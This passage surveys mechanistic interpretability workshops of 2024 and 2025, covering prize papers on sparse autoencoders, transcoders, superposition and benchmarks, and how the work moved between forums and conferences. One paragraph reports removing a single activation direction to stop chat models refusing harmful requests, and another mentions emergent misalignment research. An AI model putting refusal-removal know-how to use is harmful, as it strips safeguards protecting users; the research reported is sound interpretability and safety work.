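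He acknowledged, about his first problem, that nobody had yet shown that large language models contain components that are simultaneously redundant in this way. Some kind of redundancy is common, but often each component adds a little to the result, and then testing them one at a time works. The argument shows that a standard method could miss causes, but not how often it does.

### A yardstick from board games

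The other honourable mention, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024), addressed the difficulty of evaluating sparse autoencoders. Nobody knows which features a language model really uses, so researchers cannot directly check whether an autoencoder has found them. They had relied on indirect signs, such as how few features are active at once and how well the model works when they replace its activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. The paper proposed using models for which some of the features are already known.

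The models were trained to predict the next move in written records of chess or Othello games, the chess model on 16 million games between people and the Othello model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Neither was given the board position, but the chess model makes legal moves 99.8% of the time. Earlier researchers had shown that probes can read the position of the pieces from both models' activations, so a good autoencoder should have features such as "there is a knight on f3".

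The researchers trained over 500 autoencoders for each game and scored them in two ways. For *coverage*, they found the single feature that best detected each combination of piece and square, 768 in chess and 128 in Othello. They scored each of these features from 0 to 1, penalising false alarms and misses, and averaged the scores. For *reconstruction*, they identified the features that correctly indicated some fact about the position at least 95% of the time, then tried to rebuild the board in new games from those features alone.

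| Method | Coverage, chess | Coverage, Othello | Reconstruction, chess | Reconstruction, Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Probe | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The top row shows that the autoencoders were detecting something the models had learned. The bottom row shows that they did worse than a probe. A probe should be expected to do better because it is trained on the right answers, but its success also proves that the information was there, and even the best autoencoders missed some of it. The low coverage scores suggest that many facts about the board had no single feature devoted to them.

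Karvonen and colleagues also introduced a way of training autoencoders. The usual method penalises the sum of the features' activations, to encourage the autoencoder to use only a few features. But one feature with an activation of 4 gets the same penalty as four features with activations of 1, so the penalty doesn't directly favour using fewer features. It also makes all activations too small. Their method raises each activation to a power *p* before adding them up. If *p* is 0.2, the penalty is about 1.3 for the single feature and still 4 for the four features. Training with a low *p* from the start tends to get stuck, so the method starts with *p* at 1 and gradually lowers it to 0.2.

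By most measures, this did about as well as a rival design that needs 50% more computation each time it runs. Autoencoders with 8,192 features scored no better than those with 4,096 on the older measures, but did better on the two new ones, coverage and reconstruction.

The authors acknowledged that their scores apply only to chess and Othello, and that they had chosen the list of board properties themselves. An autoencoder might find a real feature that is missing from the list, and it would not count toward the score. High scores also don't show that the features are useful for anything. Nobody has an equivalent list of right answers for ordinary language, where researchers most want to use autoencoders.

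### What the choices suggest

Three of the five papers, on circuit tests, redundant causes and board games, test or criticise the field's own methods. Huang and colleagues also rechecked an earlier circuit, though mainly to show that their tool worked. This is evidence against the idea of a circle that protects its favourite results. The organisers gave a prize to a team that reported faults in both the original result on induction heads and the Mary and John circuit. Nanda, one of the Vienna organisers, and Olah, one of the speakers, were authors of the original paper on induction heads, and Arthur Conmy, a panellist, had helped to find the Mary and John circuit.

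Of the $1,750 in prize money, $1,500 went to a theory and a new tool, and $250 to a test of existing work. The organisers evidently valued criticism, but they valued new ideas more. Critics challenged the first-prize paper's central claim for lacking a proper comparison.

None of the seven organisers was an author of a winning paper. Of the 26 authors, 21 gave a university as their affiliation, and none listed Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Of the other five, three were independent researchers on the board-game paper, and two were at Microsoft Research India and FAR AI. One of the independent researchers, Logan Smith, had written a LessWrong post with his co-author Jannik Brinkmann about taking the square root of the usual autoencoder penalty, which is closely related to the method in the paper. The bridge view predicts this sort of route from forum to peer review.

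Some of the winners had close ties. David Bau, who gave the workshop's opening talk, was an author of the board-game paper and commented on a draft of Mueller's. Bau, Mueller and two other authors of the board-game paper had also worked together on the earlier study of Pythia. Their co-authors on that study included Yonatan Belinkov, who had publicly complained about the field's neglect of earlier research and who also commented on Mueller's draft. The board-game paper built on a 2023 BlackboxNLP paper about Othello by Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg. These ties suggest a small circle of researchers, but one that included members of the older NLP community.

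The five winners are weak evidence about the other 88 accepted papers. The organisers picked them because they stood out, so they could look like this even if most of the rest had weak baselines. It is also unclear whether the organisers favoured critical work. Three of the five winners tested existing methods, which would be unremarkable if half of the accepted papers did so, but would be strong evidence of a preference if only a tenth did. The organisers published the size of the prizes but not the judges' names or their reasons. Mueller thanked the workshop's reviewers for helpful comments, which suggests that the reviews of that paper were useful, but it is only one of the 93 accepted.

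## The prize and spotlight papers of 2025

No list of prizes from the San Diego workshop is readily available, so it is unclear whether the organisers gave any. They did choose spotlights, which are papers singled out for a short talk or a mark of distinction. One was by Ferrao, van der Lende, Lichkovski and Neo. The announcement, *Mechinterp Spotlight*, doesn't give the paper's title, so readers can't tell from it what the organisers were rewarding or whether the paper was frank about its limitations. The number of spotlights also seems to be unpublished, so it is hard to tell how selective the organisers were.

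More is known about three other papers. A researcher who presented all three summarised each in a sentence in *NeurIPS 2025* (2025), a post published five days after the workshop. Nothing in the post suggests that any of them was a spotlight, so they are examples of what the organisers accepted, but may not be what they most admired. Two are about superposition, and the third is a benchmark.

### How superposition could make a network easy to fool

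An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input, such as a photograph, that makes a network give the wrong answer. A person may not notice the change. Researchers have long wondered why attacks designed for one network often work on another, and why some categories are easier to attack than others. The first paper explains both as results of interference between features in superposition.

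Features in superposition can't all be at right angles to one another, so their directions overlap. Suppose each feature *j* has a direction *v*ⱼ of length 1 and is present with strength *x*ⱼ. The network's activations are then the sum of all the *x*ⱼ*v*ⱼ. If a later part of the network looks for feature *i* by taking the dot product with *v*ᵢ, it gets

xᵢ + Σ xⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summing over every other feature j

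The first term is the correct value and the rest is interference. Interference usually does little harm because only a few features are present at once. If the overlap between directions is 0.1 and two other features are fully present, the interference is 0.2, which the network can learn to filter out. But if someone alters the input so that 50 other features each rise by 0.2, the interference is 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1. The network then detects feature *i* at full strength, although it is absent and no other feature has changed by much.

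These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the explanation could cover both puzzles. If two networks arrange their features similarly, the same small changes will produce interference in both, so an attack on one will work on the other. A category will be easier to imitate if its features overlap heavily with many others.

A rival explanation is that a network relies on faint patterns that help it classify its training images but that people don't notice. An attacker could change these patterns without visibly changing the picture, and another network trained on the same images would probably have learned them too. An attack that works on both networks therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. A better experiment would keep the data the same, vary the number of neurons so that the network needs more or less superposition, and check whether it becomes easier or harder to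 fool. Even then, a larger network might differ in other ways that affect its resistance to attack.

### Why some features form a circle

According to the second paper, correlations in the training data shape how networks arrange their features and can produce the ordered circles and clusters of related meanings that researchers have observed in language models.

If features occur independently, any overlap between their directions is a nuisance, and a network does best to spread them out. But if features are correlated, some overlap can be useful. For example, texts that mention January may be more likely than most to mention February. If the two directions overlap, the presence of January slightly raises the network's estimate for February, which is often correct.

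For example, this could lead a network to arrange the months of the year in a circle. Twelve evenly spaced directions in a plane are 30 degrees apart, so January would have a dot product of about 0.87 with February, 0 with April and −1 with July. This would suit a network trained on texts in which neighbouring months often appear together and opposite months rarely do. It would be a poor arrangement if the months appeared independently, because January would interfere strongly with most of the others.

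This bears on the dispute over whether the shapes in Park and colleagues' prize-winning paper from Vienna mean anything. An explanation based on correlations gives researchers something more specific to test. They could train a model on text with the names of the months shuffled, so that neighbouring months no longer appeared together. If the correlations are responsible, the circle should disappear or the months should appear around it in a different order. An unchanged circle would count against the explanation.

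Together, the two papers could help explain why attacks transfer between networks. If correlations in the data determine which features overlap, networks trained on similar data should have similar interference, and so similar weaknesses. But the rival explanation also predicts that networks trained on the same data will share weaknesses, so this would not rule it out.

### Finding text that activates a feature

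The third paper introduced ContextBench, a benchmark for methods that generate fluent text to activate a chosen feature or bring out a chosen behaviour.

Researchers who study image networks can start with random pixels and adjust them gradually until a neuron responds strongly. Olah and colleagues used images made this way as part of their evidence for curve detectors. This method is harder to apply to text because one word can't be gradually changed into another. A search can swap words until a feature is highly active, but the result may be gibberish. Researchers learn little from such text about when the feature responds in ordinary use.

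Fluency makes the result easier to interpret but the search harder, because the text that activates a feature most strongly may be nonsense, while the most natural text may barely activate it. A benchmark therefore needs to score both activation and fluency. Even a method that does well on both can mislead if it finds only one kind of example. A feature for legal language might respond to both contracts and court judgments, but it would look narrower than it is if the method generated only contracts.

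InversionView, which won second prize in 2024, finds the inputs that could have produced a given activation. ContextBench tests methods that instead start from a feature or behaviour and look for text that triggers it. Such methods could help someone who suspects a model behaves badly in certain situations but doesn't know which ones.

A benchmark also makes it harder to justify a new method for writing such text with just a few impressive examples, because readers can ask how older methods score on the same tasks. This comparison is what critics of the field wanted, provided that the tasks resemble the ones researchers care about and the older methods are tested fairly.

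### Whether the subjects changed

Nothing in these three papers suggests that researchers moved away from the field's basic questions between the two workshops. Two study superposition, which the Vienna organisers had listed among the topics they most wanted, and ContextBench had a predecessor in the board-game benchmark that received an honourable mention in 2024. None is mainly about circuits, but the post covers only one researcher's papers, and people who work on superposition often write more than one paper about it. It would also be unfair to compare these papers directly with the 2024 winners, because judges had picked those as the best.

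The programme for the third workshop is slightly better evidence of a shift towards practical uses. When Lee and Arcuschin Moreno proposed the workshop, they described the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches as just emerging. But researchers can argue about priorities for some time before they change what they work on, and the Vienna organisers had also invited work on practical applications.

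Counting the subjects of all the accepted papers in both years would be a better test, though the obvious categories overlap. Karvonen and colleagues' board-game paper compared sparse autoencoders with probes, so it would count both as work on a fashionable method and as a test of that method against a simpler one. The share of each year's autoencoder papers that included such a comparison would be more informative. If that share rose, the field would have become more demanding, even if autoencoders were just as popular.

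## Where the papers came from and where they went

Four of the five papers that won prizes in Vienna later appeared at a main conference. The organisers had refused work that a conference or journal had already accepted, so all four papers still had to pass full review elsewhere. The table gives each paper's prize, as listed on the ICML workshop's site, the date of its first preprint, and its later publication.

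| Paper | First preprint | Prize, July 2024 | Later publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | June 2024 | First | ICLR, April 2025 |
| Huang and colleagues | May 2024 | Second | NeurIPS, December 2024 |
| Shi and colleagues | October 2024 | Third | NeurIPS, December 2024 |
| Mueller | July 2024 | Honourable mention | None known |
| Karvonen and colleagues | July 2024 | Honourable mention | NeurIPS, December 2024 |

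NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of its submissions in 2024, so this is a good record. NeurIPS announced its decisions on 25 September, five weeks after Saarland University published its notice of the second prize, *Top Paper Prize at the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2024), so the workshop's judges can't have been following them. Reviewers whom the workshop's organisers had not chosen therefore thought well of most of the prize-winning papers, which is evidence that the standards for the prizes were not loose. The other 88 accepted papers probably did less well, but nobody seems to have published a count for all 93.

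Mueller's paper is mainly an argument about what existing methods could miss, with one short demonstration. Workshops tend to be more welcoming to such papers than conferences are, and Mueller may never have submitted it to a conference.

### Which came first

NeurIPS's 2024 deadline for full papers was 22 May, a week before the workshop's. The three NeurIPS papers had therefore already been submitted to the conference, and the workshop can't have prompted those submissions. It could still have helped the authors. The workshop's decisions came on 23 June, the conference's reviews reached authors at the end of July, and final versions were due in late October, so an author who heard a good objection at a poster in Vienna had time to prepare an answer.

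Park and colleagues are the only prize winners whose conference deadline, 1 October for ICLR, fell after the workshop. They reported results only for Gemma in the abstract of their June preprint and added LLaMA-3 in the conference version. Reviewers often ask for a second model when a result depends on one small one, so a workshop or conference reviewer may have prompted the addition. A reader of the preprint may also have suggested it, or it may have been the authors' own idea. NeurIPS may also have rejected the paper in the meantime, which would not normally be public.

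Reviews from the main NeurIPS conference may have improved the papers submitted to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop in San Diego. The workshop's organisers welcomed papers under review for NeurIPS and set a deadline of 22 August 2025. Authors had received the conference's reviews in late July, so they could correct their mistakes before submitting to the workshop.

### From forum post to paper

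The authors of several forum posts from early 2024 turned them into papers. On 30 April, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, presented a way of finding circuits that pass through a model's MLP layers. In these layers, which alternate with the attention layers, thousands of neurons process each position in the text separately. A sparse autoencoder can describe what comes out of an MLP layer, but not how the layer computed it. A *transcoder* takes the layer's input, *x*, and learns to predict its output using a few features from a large dictionary:

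T(x) = D · ReLU(Ex + b) + c

Each row of E detects one feature, and the matching column of D gives the direction that the feature adds to the output. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* and *c* are learned constants. Training penalises any difference between T(x) and the layer's real output. It also penalises the total activation of the features, so that few are active at once.

With a transcoder for each of two layers, a researcher can calculate how much an earlier feature *j* directly adds to a later feature *i*:

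zⱼ(x) × (dⱼ · eᵢ)

Here zⱼ(x) is the activation of feature *j* on this text, dⱼ is the direction it adds, and eᵢ is the direction that feature *i* detects. If *j* has activation 3 and the dot product of dⱼ and eᵢ is 0.5, then *j* adds 1.5 to *i*. The dot product is the same for every text, so researchers can work out which features are connected before running the model, and then check which connections matter for a given sentence.

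Before any conference reviewed the work, the authors claimed in the forum post that transcoders performed about as well as sparse autoencoders, the standard method, on measures of fidelity and sparsity. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), a preprint from June, compares the two methods on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The authors also judged how interpretable the features were without knowing which method had produced them, and found transcoders at least as good. They then used transcoders to re-examine the greater-than circuit, which had failed all three of the strict tests that Shi and colleagues devised.

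NeurIPS accepted *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* as a poster for its main conference that December. The authors must have submitted it within about three weeks of the forum post, so they were probably preparing both at once.

Another group did much the same that spring. Andy Arditi, Nanda and others reported on the AI Alignment Forum that they could stop chat models from refusing harmful requests by removing a single direction from the models' activations. They described the post as a preview of a coming paper, which NeurIPS also accepted. The post, the one on transcoders and the announcement of the Vienna workshop appeared within five days of one another on the forum's *Interpretability (ML & AI)* list. These researchers were using the forum to reach their colleagues early, and already intended to go through conference review.

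*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest example of how posts changed on the way to becoming a paper. Three of its five authors listed themselves as independent. The group had posted the work in instalments between January and March 2024, first on a two-layer model, then on GPT-2 small, and finally on each of GPT-2 small's attention heads. In the title of the January post, they announced that sparse autoencoders work on attention layer outputs. By June, sparse autoencoders were already in wide use, so the group no longer considered this their main contribution and wanted instead to persuade other researchers that the tool was useful.

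The researchers joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and trained an autoencoder on it, so each feature's direction has a section for each head. They estimated a head's share of responsibility for a feature by dividing the length of its section by the total length of all the sections. If one head's section is 15 times as long as each of the other eleven, its share is 15/26, or 58%. They used these shares to find the ten features most associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, then read through them by hand. They estimated that at least 90% of the heads do several unrelated jobs. They also found that some induction heads mostly continue long repeated passages while others respond to short ones, which may explain why the model has so many.

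The paper includes the kind of statistical caution critics had asked for. The authors judged 30 random features per layer and found 80% interpretable on average in GPT-2 small, but only 66% in the one layer they tested of the larger Gemma-2B. For a single layer, finding 24 of 30 features interpretable is compatible with a true rate from about 63% to 90%. The authors gave confidence intervals in an appendix and warned that the samples were small and that human judgement may be flawed.

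Their baseline for fidelity was less demanding. They measured how much of the model's performance survives when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations, compared with setting those activations to zero. If the model's prediction error is normally 3.0, rises to 4.0 with zeros and is 3.2 with the reconstruction, the autoencoder has recovered 80% of the loss. This shows that it preserves most of what the layer does, but zeros are easy to beat, so a demanding reviewer would also want a comparison with another method.

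The paper probably went to the Vienna workshop. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) cites it through an OpenReview page from June 2024, when the organisers announced their decisions. No main conference version seems to have followed. This counts slightly against the bridge view, since its authors were independent researchers who had started on forums, the people the workshop was supposed to help. But they wrote a careful paper, and they may have been content with a workshop publication.

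By 2025 a forum post and a workshop paper could appear at almost the same time. Anna Soligo, Nanda and two colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to give one narrow kind of bad answer starts behaving badly in general. They published a preprint and a forum post in June. ICML lists their paper among the posters at the July workshop Actionable Interpretability, so they had probably submitted it before most forum readers saw it.

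### Separating the workshop's effect

Nanda co-authored all four of these projects. MATS lists the transcoders paper by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda as the work of two of its fellows. A new researcher can learn how to take a paper through conference review from a mentor who has already done it. The workshop may therefore have added very little for these researchers, however well their papers did later.

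Strong papers do well almost everywhere, so accepted papers would reach conferences more often than rejected ones even if the Vienna reviewers had only recognised the best submissions and had no effect on them. Comparing the 93 accepted papers with the 50 rejected ones would therefore not show that the workshop helped anyone.

A better comparison would use papers near the borderline for acceptance. Those that just got in and those that just missed should be of similar quality, so if acceptance itself helps, more of the first group should go on to be published. The researcher would have to leave out papers already under review at NeurIPS, because they were submitted there before the workshop replied. The sample would also be small. If 10 of the 20 papers just above the line reached a conference, against six of the 20 just below it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about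 one time in three. Data from several years would help, but the Seoul organisers accepted papers from ICML's main programme, and those would have to be left out too.

Even this comparison would measure only the benefit of acceptance, because rejected authors also received reviews and may have learned more from them. To find out whether the reviews helped, someone would need to check whether each paper changed after review in the ways its reviewers had requested. If a reviewer asked for a comparison with probes in June and the authors added one by July, the workshop would deserve some credit. Most of the reviews are private, so only the organisers and authors could check this at present.

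### What stayed on Anthropic's site

Anthropic published its interpretability research on its own site before the workshops and has continued to do so. In the January 2024 instalment of its *Circuits Updates*, the team said they were sharing some minor points because they were unlikely ever to write a paper about them. The company's largest studies also appear on the site. In May 2024, about a week before the Vienna deadline, the team reported extracting millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. In March 2025 they published two long articles tracing the computations of a later Claude model, using a variant of the transcoder whose features can contribute to several later layers. In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and others published a study there of a "global workspace" in language models. In cognitive science, where the term comes from, it means a shared store that makes information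 available to many mental processes.

Anthropic's researchers have little reason to change how they publish. Their articles are much too long for a nine-page limit, they already have a large audience, and their careers depend less on conference papers than doctoral students' careers do. Olah could speak at the workshops by invitation, without submitting a paper for review.

Besides the lack of outside review, the drawback is that other researchers can't repeat most of the experiments on Claude because they don't have its weights. They can still test the methods on other models. In 2025, BlackboxNLP accepted a paper on circuit-tracer, a library that Hanna and Anthropic researchers wrote and tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters. In a 2026 paper at ICML's main conference, researchers tested their own method on an example from the March 2025 articles, in which the model has to name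 the capital of the state that contains a given city. By then, work on transcoders had appeared first on a forum, then at NeurIPS, then on a company website, and then again in peer-reviewed research.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and colleagues, is the one partial exception to Anthropic's habit. Joshua Batson, Jack Lindsey and Jeff Wu of Anthropic co-wrote it, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in September 2025, eight months after the preprint. But it was a survey by people from many institutions, so it doesn't show that Anthropic had begun submitting its own main experiments to journals.

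### The other interpretability meetings

The workshops' organisers also took part in other interpretability meetings. The *Proceedings of the 7th BlackboxNLP Workshop*, from November 2024, include a paper by Curt Tigges, Oskar Hollinsworth, Atticus Geiger and Nanda on how language models represent sentiment. Geiger and Nanda had helped organise the Vienna workshop within the previous four months. In December, NeurIPS hosted a workshop on interventions in foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks. Geiger gave the first invited talk and later joined Nanda on the panel.

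The overlap was greatest at Actionable Interpretability in July 2025. Been Kim and Sarah Schwettmann gave invited talks there, five months before their keynotes in San Diego. Seven of the twelve San Diego organisers listed by NeurIPS also took part. Fazl Barez was on the panel with Naomi Saphra, and Nanda, Geiger, Soligo, Stefan Heimersheim, Martin Wattenberg and Sarah Wiegreffe had posters.

One of those posters, *MIB*, presented a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability by an unusually broad group of 23 authors, including Geiger, Wiegreffe, Mueller, Bau and Belinkov. *MIB* compared methods for finding circuits and for locating a chosen variable inside a model. On the second task, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. BlackboxNLP's organisers then based their 2025 competition on the benchmark. People from both communities had built it together before the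 San Diego workshop took place.

The same people also appear at a regional meeting in New England. At NEMI (2024), Max Tegmark gave the welcome, and Wattenberg and Schwettmann gave keynotes. At NEMI (2025), Andrew Lee presented a poster on the day submissions closed for San Diego. So several of the San Diego organisers had probably heard Schwettmann speak before sending the invitation. Many of the organisers and speakers at all these meetings seem to come from a fairly small group.

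Vision researchers were more separate, though still linked through joint research. CVPR lists eight organisers for its 2025 workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision. None of them served on the committee in Vienna, San Diego or Seoul, but one, Rohit Gandikota, had a poster at Actionable Interpretability with Bau, who spoke in Vienna.

Shared organisers don't guarantee that authors read one another's papers. In 2024 Huang and colleagues traced their small transformer's addition errors to its neglect of the ones digits. A year later, BlackboxNLP accepted a paper whose authors found that large language models look only one digit ahead when adding, and fail when a carry has to pass through several columns. The fault is nearly the same, but in much bigger models. If the later authors knew of the Vienna result, they could have checked whether the same kind of attention heads were responsible.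 If they didn't, this would be a small example of the duplicated work Casper had complained about.
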